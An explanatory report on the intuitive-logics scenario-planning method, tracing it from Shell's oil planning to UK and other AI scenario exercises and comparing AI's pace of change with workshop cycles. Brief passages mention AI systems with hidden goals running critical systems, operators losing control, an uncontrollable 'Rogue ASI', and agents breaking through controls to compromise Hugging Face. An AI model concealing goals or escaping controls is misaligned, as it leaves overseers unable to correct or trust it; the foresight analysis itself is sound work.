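# How well workshop-based scenario planning (intuitive logics) fits fast-moving AI development

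## What is the intuitive logics method, and what was it designed for?

Intuitive logics is a method of scenario planning, the practice of preparing for an uncertain future by describing several versions of it. A group, usually in a series of workshops, lists the forces that could shape a question, picks the few that matter most and are hardest to predict, and uses them to develop a handful of contrasting stories. The group normally doesn't assign probabilities to the stories. Oil planners shaped the method in the early 1970s, and consultancies and governments later adopted it. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science applied it to artificial intelligence, which raises the question of how well a method made for oilfields and refineries suits a technology that changes by the month.

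Scholars agree fairly well on what a scenario is, but less on how to make one. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found that the academic literature shares a core definition of a scenario as a plausible story about the future that depends on external forces and belongs to a set of real alternatives. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, borrowed the phrase "methodological chaos" to describe the methods that had accumulated over thirty years of practice. Scholars usually sort these methods into three schools: intuitive logics; the French tradition of *la prospective*, which leans towards the future people ought to want; and a group of techniques that adjust statistical trends for the probability of events that might change them. Intuitive logics is the dominant school, and Chermack, Crawford and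 colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call it the standard scenario method.

### From nuclear strategy to oil

The practice of writing out futures as stories goes back to Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military after the Second World War. Kahn used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might start, and in 1961 he left RAND to found the Hudson Institute and take on questions beyond defence (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008, *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*). He and a co-author later described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that show how a situation could come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

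Shell turned to Kahn's idea because its forecasts looked unreliable. In 1965 the company introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned its activities six years ahead, from the wellhead to the filling station. According to Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), six years soon seemed too short for an industry with such long lead times, so Shell ran experimental studies out to the year 2000. These suggested that the oil market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, with abrupt changes in price, which a system that planned for existing trends to continue could not handle. Pierre Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach there. The trial combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime or keep it. Wack judged the four resulting scenarios not much help, because they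 yielded only obvious and conflicting strategies.

Wack then joined the planners in London, who completed their first formal round of scenarios in November 1971. According to Shell's (2013) celebratory history of its own scenarios, Wack presented six scenarios to senior managers in September 1972 and held their attention for three hours. Three assumed that oil supply would be disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation, and differed in how the consuming countries would respond. The other three showed managers what they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One of these required three miracles at once: enormous finds in every oil province, producers happy to exchange their reserves for cash they could not spend, and no war or accident to disturb a system with no spare capacity.

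In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and crude went from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. The method's fame dates from that autumn, though part of the story is legend. Wack admitted that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really been acting on the 1972 scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the team for *Living in the Futures* (2013). They found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, including the oil crisis. BP had also seen a supply squeeze coming, in a 1967 study mentioned in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives. Practitioners tend to answer that scenarios are for learning and were never meant as predictions.

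The Stanford Research Institute also did early scenario work in the United States. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's team in the early 1980s, brought the Shell approach to Global Business Network, a consultancy he started with Wack and others later that decade. The consultancy promoted a two-by-two grid, which crosses two uncertainties to produce four stories. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) argues that this technique had become so dominant that most practitioners did not know there were more than two dozen others. Yet the grid was never central to Shell's own practice, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. It looks much like the approach Wack had tried in France and found inadequate.

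### The steps

*Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) divides the standard process into eight stages. Other writers count the stages differently but put them in nearly the same order. A good worked example is *White Paper on Business of 6G* (Yrjölä, Ahokangas and Matinmikko-Blue, 2020), which explored how companies might make money from the successor to 5G mobile networks. The workshops ran by teleconference from January to April 2020, with homework between sessions.

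The process starts with a focal question and a time horizon, in this case the business of 6G in 2030–2035. Participants then list *driving forces*, which are trends or pressures outside the user's control that shape that future. Schwartz advised starting with the firms, customers and rules that bear directly on the question, then working outwards to the wider world. The 6G participants, who came from universities, the telecoms industry, standards work, government and elsewhere, listed 146 forces. A group can't reason about that many forces at once, so it normally clusters those that influence each other or share a theme.

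Participants then rank each force by how much it matters to the focal question and how uncertain its outcome is. Forces that matter a lot but are fairly predictable go into every story as common background, as urbanisation did for the 6G group. Shell's planners called the most predictable of these predetermined elements. Wack's example was monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone who knows the river can predict what will happen at Benares some days later. Forces that are both important and uncertain are the *critical uncertainties*, which distinguish the scenarios from one another. The 6G group was also more inclined to choose a force as a critical uncertainty if participants disagreed widely about where to rank it.

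In the grid version, the group now turns its critical uncertainties into *axes*, which are scales between two plausible extremes. One 6G axis ran from network resources controlled by society and corporations to resources controlled by individuals, and another ran from standardised services to customised ones. Crossing the two gave four quadrants, each the basis for a story. The 6G group did this with three pairs of axes, which produced twelve scenarios.

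Twelve is a lot for a *scenario set*, the stories that one exercise produces, which more usually has three to five. Wack came to think that even the six of 1972 had been far too many. Wack's sequel, *Shooting the Rapids* (1985), describes a well-known futurist who had just presented six scenarios and asked for an opinion. Wack called them beautifully written and then, when pressed, impenetrable. Shell went down to three by the mid-1970s, found that managers picked the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 usually wrote two.

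Each quadrant still needs a logic, an explanation of why its elements fit together and how the present could lead to that future. Schwartz said this part was not mechanical and compared it to playing with a set of issues, regrouping them until a story emerges. For instance, in the 6G quadrant with customised services and individual control, open interfaces and standard components have made devices cheap, and cooperatives and sharing schemes have developed to counterbalance the big platforms.

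Once the scenarios are written, planners use them to *stress-test* a plan, which means checking how it would fare in each one. Davis (2002), then head of Shell's scenario team, reported in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* that Shell's managing directors required every planning unit to show that its strategy was robust in this way. Planners may also choose *signposts*, observable events that would suggest one scenario is becoming more likely. The 6G group's process included signposts. Shell was still considering how to build an early-warning system of this kind thirty years after it began using scenarios.

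### How long it takes

Four months is quick by the standards of the classic projects. Wilkinson and Kupers report that Joseph Jaworski, who led Shell's team in the 1990s, spent his first six months in the job on more than 100 interviews with executives, each three or four hours long, to learn what the scenarios should cover. They also report that a set Shell's planners developed with the Chinese government took a year. Neither figure includes the time a large organisation needs to absorb the scenarios. After the 1992 round, Shell held more than 50 workshops around the world to connect the scenarios to strategy. Shell's original effort took even longer. The company began experimenting in 1971, extended the work to its central offices and some of its larger companies in 1972, and recommended it to the whole group only in 1973. Wack thought it almost impossible to get useful scenarios without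 first writing an exploratory set that nobody could act on.

A fair measure of the method's pace is therefore the *workshop cycle*, the time from the start of one exercise to the start of the next, including drafting, publication and use. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) puts the interval between Shell's global scenarios at three years, which roughly matches the sets of 1992, 1995, 1998, 2001 and 2005. Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds between November 1971 and 2013, or about one every fifteen months, but their figure includes updates. They also report that in the last decade of that period Shell stopped following a regular schedule and began to revise, discard or replace scenarios as needed. So the company shortened the cycle when it had reason to, and quicker variants exist elsewhere, but the normal practice was to produce a substantial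 new set every few years, with lighter revision in between.

### Four assumptions that suited oil

A cycle that long makes sense only if the driving forces outlast the exercise, as they mostly did in oil. To judge how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that failed to arrive, Wack's team wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years. The team chose these figures because they were the typical times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. A year of interviews and workshops is short by comparison. The driving forces also changed slowly, since reserves, import needs and long-term price agreements do not shift from one meeting to the next. The team had expected the supply disruption in 1975. It came two years early, but the analysis still held because the same forces caused it.

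Events did occasionally surprise Shell. Its 1998 scenarios treated globalisation as a trend with no alternative. Shortly after they appeared, protests broke out in Seattle and the trade talks there collapsed, which Cornelius and colleagues call difficult to reconcile with that premise. Shell addressed the problem in its next scenarios, in 2001, and concluded that globalisation would continue, with qualifications. Because its assets last for decades, Shell could wait three years for that answer.

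Ranking forces by importance and uncertainty also requires participants to understand them. Shell, which produced about a tenth of the world's oil and gas before the crises of the 1970s, employed many people who did. Its exploration and production staff could estimate the likelihood of one of the three miracles. They saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any single oil province, and only a very small chance of finding them in all provinces at once. The managers who heard such estimates were used to deciding whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, based on geological theory and comparable rock structures. Shell was less familiar with politics. The planners had to study the producing countries one by one, but they had time to do so, and an oil company could assess the countries' reserves and their need for money.

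The grid also requires axes that can vary independently. Yrjölä and colleagues make this a rule of the method, which is to choose "two unrelated polar dimensions". All four quadrants are possible only if either end of one axis can occur with either end of the other. If the axes always rise and fall together, two of the quadrants describe worlds that cannot exist, and the group has two scenarios instead of four. In the French trial the axes were plausibly independent, because the supply of gas from new fields had little to do with whether France would bring its oil regime into line with European policy. Oil offered other pairs like this, in which one axis depended on geology and the other on governments.

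Even so, Wack was wary of treating variables in isolation. Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of Wack's private papers, gives his view as being that in the real world a single variable never moves alone. Shell's later scenarios came out of long work on how producers, consumers and companies would react to each other, done partly to find out which combinations were impossible. An objection to separate axes therefore applies much more strongly to the consultants' grid than to the older Shell practice.

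Kahn's "step by step" also assumes that a group can build each story by causal steps from the present. Wack's reasoning about Iran shows how well this could work. The team calculated that the industry would find more oil in Iran than it pumped for about five years, then pump more than it found for the next five. The number of years that Iran's reserves would last at current production would therefore drop fast in every scenario, and a government in that position would rather raise prices than output. Any manager could check each step in this reasoning. The pressure behind the 1973 price jump had built up over years in quantities that planners could chart, although the jump looked sudden from outside the industry. Nothing could relieve that pressure quickly, and the team estimated that even a wartime crash programme would not have delivered alternative fuels before the 1980s.

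Causal chains of this kind rely on experience of how the system has behaved before. In *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) call for more historical analysis in intuitive logics but warn that important future events may have no precedent. Oil planners could tolerate this risk because a new oil province or a rival fuel would take many years to matter, and they could expect to revise their scenarios several times before then.

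## How have scenario workshops on AI been run?

The UK Government Office for Science built AI scenarios in 2023 and again in 2026, both times looking ahead to 2030. These two sets are the most useful case for judging the method, because the same office took much the same approach before and after three years of rapid change in AI. Think tanks and business organisations have also produced AI scenarios, with one set built around a one-day workshop and another developed over most of a year. Few of these exercises follow the textbook version of intuitive logics exactly.

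### The first UK set

The Government Office for Science worked quickly in 2023 so that its scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted that November. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and rounds of peer review, according to the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The report is dated January 2024, but the office published it in April 2025.

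The scenarios focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The office built the scenarios by combining workshop techniques from its own handbook, the Futures Toolkit, with *morphological analysis*, which involves listing the possible states of several variables and ruling out inconsistent combinations. It wanted to draw on the judgement of a large group and to handle uncertainties that affect one another in a more structured way.

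The early steps were close to the textbook method. The team used desk research and workshops to draw up 27 smaller uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves and whether developers would run short of computing power. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties: *capability* (the range and difficulty of tasks AI systems can do), who owns the systems and who can access them, how safe they are, how widely people and businesses use them, and how far countries cooperate or come into conflict.

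In every scenario, the team also assumed four developments that it considered fairly certain, much as Shell did with its predetermined elements. It expected the leading models to keep improving for a few years, a handful of companies to stay at or near the front, AI to worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more services to depend on machine learning. The team took some improvement for granted, so the capability uncertainty was about how far and how fast models would improve.

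Each critical uncertainty then became an axis with two possible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of the capability axis, AI systems improve gradually and act only in response to a person. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals. The access axis runs from models that a few large technology companies own and host to open-source models that start-ups and individuals can run themselves. The office admitted that allowing only two outcomes per axis was unrealistic, but it needed to do so to reduce the number of scenarios.

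Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations, far more than policymakers could use. The team therefore checked all 40 pairs of ends from different axes and rejected those that were implausible or incoherent. Rejecting a single pair removes eight combinations, because the other three axes have eight possible settings. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts then voted, which helped the office choose the five it judged most diverse and interesting.

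In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, developers release very capable but unreliable open-source models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms control narrower systems, which businesses use to automate jobs, and this angers the public. In *AI 'Wild West'*, many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with the number of them and with tools made for malicious use. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, very general systems are spreading fast through the economy, and one of them may be so general that nobody can test it for every use. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow, uptake is patchy and investors are looking for the next big technology.

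The office deliberately made all of these futures uncomfortable. It wanted officials to test their own policies against the scenarios, so it left out any new action by the UK government. This fits the method's focus on forces outside the user's control, since the user here is the government. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require new government action, so the office excluded largely benign scenarios and sketched a positive future separately.

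The office then had a research company, Thinks, explore the five scenarios with members of the public. Participants put safety above capability. They also found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, as might be expected given how gloomy the scenarios were.

### The second UK set

The Government Office for Science published the new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Thirteen departments and agencies, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence, contributed to the workshops. The report also lists sixteen outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

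The office describes the method as the same as in 2023, but this time it updated the existing framework. It reviewed the five critical uncertainties, kept them with small changes, and split off a sixth for job losses to AI. It then rewrote the evidence behind each one, set new end points for the axes, and tested the draft scenarios in workshops and peer review. Six axes with two ends each would give 64 combinations, but the office's account of the update describes no new round of elimination and voting, and four of the five scenarios are based on those from 2023. The 2026 edition is therefore better evidence of how well an office can maintain a scenario framework than of what a new group would have produced.

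The six uncertainties are capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each. It also grouped the scenarios by whether AI progress slows down, continues at its current rate or takes off.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Who leads | Work and the economy | Safety and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
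| Slow Burn | Progress slows; AI beats experts at coding but struggles with open-ended work | The US, narrowly, with China increasingly competitive | Job losses mainly in junior roles; little extra growth | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Many companies and countries; Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe | Significant layoffs in exposed sectors; considerable growth | Attackers generally outpace defenders; operators occasionally lose control of systems |
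| Augmented Growth | Progress continues; AI can do most tasks of a remote worker | Several US companies | AI mainly assists workers; unemployment stays stable in a boom | Systems mostly safe; allies share standards |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Two US companies | Unemployment at recession levels; profits flow abroad | Systems mostly safe; serious misuse persists |
| Take-Off | AI beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks | A US public–private partnership, with China close behind | Unemployment above recession levels, alongside rapid growth | The leading system has hidden goals and runs critical systems |

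The office gives different causes for the same level of capability in different scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers reach limits in computing power, current model designs and specialised data. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce, which pushes businesses towards cheaper open models.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also start from equally capable AI but differ greatly in their effects on jobs. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power and various legal and social constraints keep people involved in most tasks, so the labour market has time to adapt. In Transformation Economy, firms automate quickly, and only half of the people they replace find new work. The resulting fall in household spending cancels almost all the growth that advanced AI would otherwise bring. Unemployment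 is higher still in Take-Off, but luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing. Each story has the internal logic that a textbook scenario needs.

The office wants every department to use the five scenarios as a shared baseline, and it declines to estimate how likely each one is. It recommends three exercises. Officials can stress-test a policy against all five. They can pick a future they would like and work backwards to the steps that would lead there (backcasting). Or they can introduce a shock, such as a leading company pulling permanently ahead of rivals that were expected to catch up, and ask which scenarios it would make more likely.

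The 2026 edition includes a worked example from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed AI would be highly capable, because it thought the main question for health policy was how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It therefore used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each further into the future. It tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI industry and others. The adapted scenarios are more specific than the originals, but the department can't use them to check how its plans would fare if AI progress slowed.

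The Government Office for Science says departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and still ask for them regularly. It doesn't give an example of a policy that changed as a result.

### Exercises outside the UK

An exercise can be much shorter than this if the organisers write the scenarios beforehand. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security in Ottawa, jointly with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people came, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers had sent them a background paper in advance and later adapted it for a public report.

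Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, build the scenarios from three variables. They allow five trajectories for capability, from a complete stall to exponential growth. AI systems are either controllable or not, and the number of leading developers is many, two or one. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they selected five:

- *AI Stall*: capabilities barely advance, but systems become more reliable and their use spreads.
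- *Precarious Precipice*: AI is just short of AGI, and one more breakthrough could take it there.
- *Hypercompetition*: rival companies or states each control an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human ability.
- *Hyperpower*: a single company or state controls the only one.
- *Rogue ASI*: nobody can control it.

They favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They did not treat AGI as a separate stage because they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They thought humans were highly unlikely to be able to control superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which they can because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Including them departs from the usual rule that every scenario in a set should be plausible.

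Participants had to work out what each future would mean for security and what governments should do about it. They discussed seven cases, with separate ones for company and state control of rival superintelligences and for American and Chinese control of a single superintelligence. The group assigned AI Stall concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even if the technology stopped advancing. In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. Several people said it was the first time they had seen such a mixed group discuss these questions. A day was evidently enough to produce useful reactions to the scenarios, but it would hardly have been enough to build them as well.

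*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, took much longer. The team began in August 2024, stopped updating the content in April 2025 and published the scenarios that July. Staff and senior fellows built the scenarios, and an independent group of experts commented in structured sessions. The team also met regularly with other people writing AI scenarios. Because design and publication took so long, it kept revising the drafts to reflect new developments in AI.

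The Centre for Future Generations gives three reasons for blending methods. First, policymakers face conflicting reports about AI and need rigorous analysis that doesn't overwhelm them. Second, technology foresight has no standard framework, so practitioners tend to choose whatever helps with the decision in hand. Third, AI capabilities are advancing at an unprecedented rate and AI may speed up its own development, which makes historical analogies less useful and traditional foresight tools harder to apply. The centre chose morphological analysis because it can handle more dimensions than a two-axis grid.

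The team started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed as independent of each other as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash mattered mainly through its effect on other factors, and job losses because they depended largely on how autonomous AI systems became. (The UK office did the opposite in 2026 and gave job losses their own axis.) The nine are yes-or-no questions, many with a numerical threshold. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese competitor. Such exact definitions are easier to check against events than the UK office's verbal descriptions of each end of an axis.

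Nine yes-or-no questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team reduced this number by examining pairs and triplets of answers and ruling out those that were contradictory or seemed implausible. For example, the team argued that no developer could be a year ahead of everyone else if the US led China by less than a year, unless an international agreement coordinated development. An AI arms race between the US and China seemed implausible before AI could speed up research.

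The team also left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered those futures unlikely. The final version has five core scenarios with two endings each. After this elimination, the Centre for Future Generations still plots the scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is.

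The Centre for Future Generations based its approach partly on Shell's 2025 Energy Security Scenarios, which combine stories with quantitative modelling of the energy system. It was interested in how Shell showed geopolitics, supply bottlenecks and scarce resources speeding up or holding back the spread of a technology, because AI similarly depends on chips and electricity.

Exercises for business stay closer to the grid. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) draws on the views of chief strategy officers and other experts, and aims to help leaders stress-test their assumptions and find strategies they won't regret in any scenario. A companion article, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026), gives the axes as AI advancement and workforce readiness. *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, from the technology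 publisher O'Reilly, considers a similar pair: AI's growing ability to replace human work and the speed at which employers adopt it. It adds that planners can repeat the exercise with other pairs, as the 6G group did.

*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) is also written for business leaders. Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton School, begins with events from the previous six months that seem to point towards very different futures. In one of these events, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single author can respond to such news faster than a workshop can, but loses the range of views a group provides.

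### How close they come to the textbook method

All of these exercises reduce uncertainty about AI to a few contrasting stories, usually set in 2030, for people who have to make plans. The UK office, CIGI, the Centre for Future Generations and the World Economic Forum all include the pace of AI progress as one of their uncertainties. The exercises differ mainly in how much participants do and how organisers choose the scenarios.

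The 2023 UK exercise kept much of the textbook process, since experts helped identify the uncertainties and voted on the shortlist, although the office drafted the narratives. At the Centre for Future Generations, experts mostly reviewed what the staff had built. The Ottawa participants joined only after the scenarios had been created. Their workshop provides good evidence about how officials use AI scenarios, but little about whether such a group could have identified the right uncertainties.

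The textbook grid also leaves organisers less choice, because its two axes determine all four scenarios. With 30 or 512 combinations, the organisers had to choose, and they did so partly on grounds other than plausibility, such as whether a scenario was interesting, relevant to policy or neglected by governments. This is reasonable if the aim is to expose weaknesses in a plan, but it makes the chosen scenarios a poor guide to what is likely. Three of the five Ottawa scenarios involve superintelligence because the organisers wanted governments to think about it, so that proportion should not be read as a forecast.

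The hybrids also make it harder to tell which part of the method produced a good or bad result. If the UK scenarios of 2023 have aged badly, the cause could be the workshop format, the reduction of each uncertainty to two extremes, or the rush to finish before the summit, and any success may be due more to the elimination step than to the intuitive part. The World Economic Forum's grid is the closest of these cases to pure intuitive logics, so it is the fairest test of objections to crossing two axes. Objections about speed and expertise also apply to the hybrids, which depend on people who understand AI and can take months to produce.

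## Do the forces driving AI change faster than a workshop cycle?

A scenario team can work slowly if the forces it studies change even more slowly. Shell's cycle of about three years was shorter than the five years it typically took to bring an oil facility into service. One objection to using intuitive logics for AI is that the driving forces now change before anyone can use the scenarios.

The easiest way to judge the objection is to divide the length of the workshop cycle by the time a driving force takes to change substantially. For Shell, a three-year cycle and a force that takes five years to change give a ratio of 0.6. For a force that grows exponentially, the natural time to use is its doubling time. If the force doubles every D months and a cycle lasts T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in one cycle. At a ratio of 1, the force doubles before the next exercise starts, and at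 a ratio of 5, it grows 32-fold.

### How fast the forces move

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. (Scenario planners also use the term for the target year of an exercise, which is unrelated.) According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of its tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%. This length indicates how hard the task is, and models usually finish several times faster than a person.

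Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months and is up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate, the ratio of project length to doubling time is 1.7 for a six-month scenario project, and the tasks within AI's reach become roughly three times longer between the first workshop and the finished report. Even the four months of online workshops on 6G would have lasted longer than one doubling.

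The rate has changed too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, perhaps shorter since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at about tenfold a year, equivalent to the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure showed no slowdown.

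A changing rate of progress is harder to plan for than a fast but steady one. The doubling time for AI's time horizon roughly halved within the life of the first UK scenario set. If it had reliably stayed at seven months, a workshop could have treated AI progress as a predetermined element, like Wack's flood at Benares.

Other forces move more slowly. The table below shows how much each force would grow during a six-month project and during eighteen months, based on METR's rates and some from the 2026 edition of the UK scenarios. The Government Office for Science took about eighteen months to get its first set of scenarios from drafting to publication.

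| Force | Approximate doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon, at the November 2026 rate | 3.6 months | 3.2× | 32× |
| AI time horizon, at the older rate | 7 months | 1.8× | 5.9× |
| Weekly ChatGPT users, up to October 2025 | 7 months | 1.8× | 5.9× |
| Performance of the leading AI computing clusters | 10 months | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| Share of UK firms using AI, since late 2023 | about 2 years | 1.2× | 1.7× |

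A conventional workshop could keep up with business adoption. About one UK firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Chip supply also changes slowly. Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, and that share will hardly change in six months. Access to AI changes faster. The Government Office for Science reports that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, now matches each leading closed model after about three months. If participants at the first workshop assume that only a handful of companies have models with a certain ability, a model with that ability may be free to download before the last workshop.

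### The two UK editions compared

The UK Government Office for Science warned in the first edition, dated January 2024 but not published until April 2025, that parts of the work might "soon become dated" and that it had worked so fast that it might have missed some evidence. It judged that, as of October 2023, the leading models had only limited abilities in planning, reasoning, memory and mathematics.

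In March 2024, two months after the date on the report, the best models had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. In April 2025, the month of publication, METR added OpenAI's o3 model to its chart, with a horizon of around 110 minutes. AI could handle tasks about 27 times longer by the time the public could read the scenarios. The workshops account for little of this gap, because the office finished them within months and most of the delay came between the date on the report and its release.

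When the second edition appeared in June 2026, the Government Office for Science had "entirely rewritten" the evidence behind its critical uncertainties. Chatbots had become agents that could carry out long tasks with little help. The largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of the cost of its Western competitors, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth. Participants in a 2023 workshop could not have had this evidence.

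The scenarios' stories changed less than the evidence did. An annex to the 2026 edition pairs each new scenario with its closest predecessor and lists the main changes in score, on scales from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes in score | The office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access 1 to 2; adoption 2 to 1 | AI is unlikely to disappoint outright, and open models should stay fairly accessible |
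| AI 'Wild West' | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 | The story now represents a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety 4 to 1; cooperation 2 to 1 | Systems with hidden goals and an international race are now central |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | None (merged into Take-Off) | – | It overlapped with Knife's Edge |
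| None | Augmented Growth | – | The set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

Only some of these changes come from the speed of AI. The office could have noticed in 2023 that mass job losses logically require wide adoption, and merging two overlapping scenarios just removed duplication. The scores are also inconsistent, with Slow Burn given a 2 for access in the annex but a 3 in the scenario itself. The annex is therefore weaker evidence that events overtook the first set of scenarios than the number of revisions suggests.

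The capability scale gives much clearer evidence. In 2023 the office considered it plausible that AI would still act only in response to a person in 2030, and it gave this lowest score to the AI Disappoints scenario. By February 2026, METR's best estimate was that leading models working on their own could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time. The bottom of the scale was therefore out of date four years before 2030. In the new edition, even the lowest score, 1, means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, including ones that beat experts at software engineering and cybersecurity.

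The top of the scale moved as well. In 2023 it stood for an early form of AGI, but in 2026 a system that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks scores only 3. As a result, some scenarios score lower than their predecessors even though their AI is stronger. For example, AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 4 with capable but narrow systems, while Transformation Economy scores 3 with systems that can do most of a remote worker's job. An official who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that expectations for AI had fallen.

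After nearly three years of very fast change in AI, the office decided that its original list of critical uncertainties still covered the main ones, and it hardly changed the list. It gave job losses their own axis, moved limits on inputs such as computing power from the access heading to the capability heading, where it thought they had a more direct effect, and renamed several categories.

### Evidence that moved within the 2026 edition

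The second edition gives two different speeds for AI progress. Its evidence annex says that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Its introduction says that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which works out to one about every three months. At the seven-month rate, the length would have reached only about 40 minutes.

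The two figures do not quite contradict each other, because seven months is the average since 2019 and the introduction covers only the last two years. The low starting point also makes progress look faster than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But even if the early rise from 4 minutes to 30 took no time, the remaining 4.6 doublings, from 30 minutes to 12 hours, would have taken five months each, which is still faster than the annex's figure.

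The edition's slowest path, which Slow Burn and Open Frontier share, was also close to being overtaken. According to an annex on capability, if progress slows, AI in 2030 can complete tasks that would take an experienced person days in areas such as software, where a computer can check the answer. METR's figure of 27 hours, reported five months after the edition came out, is already more than three eight-hour working days. The slowest path also does not list mathematics among the fields in which AI beats experts, but by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures. AI had not clearly reached other parts of that path, including the reliability of a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks.

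In the office's middle path, progress continues at its current rate and AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times METR's 27-hour time horizon, or 2.6 doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach a working month after about 9 months, in the late summer of 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. A group that met in January 2027 and took six months to report would publish shortly before the earlier date. Both dates are well before 2030, and the slowdown in the office's slow scenarios starts only after 2028.

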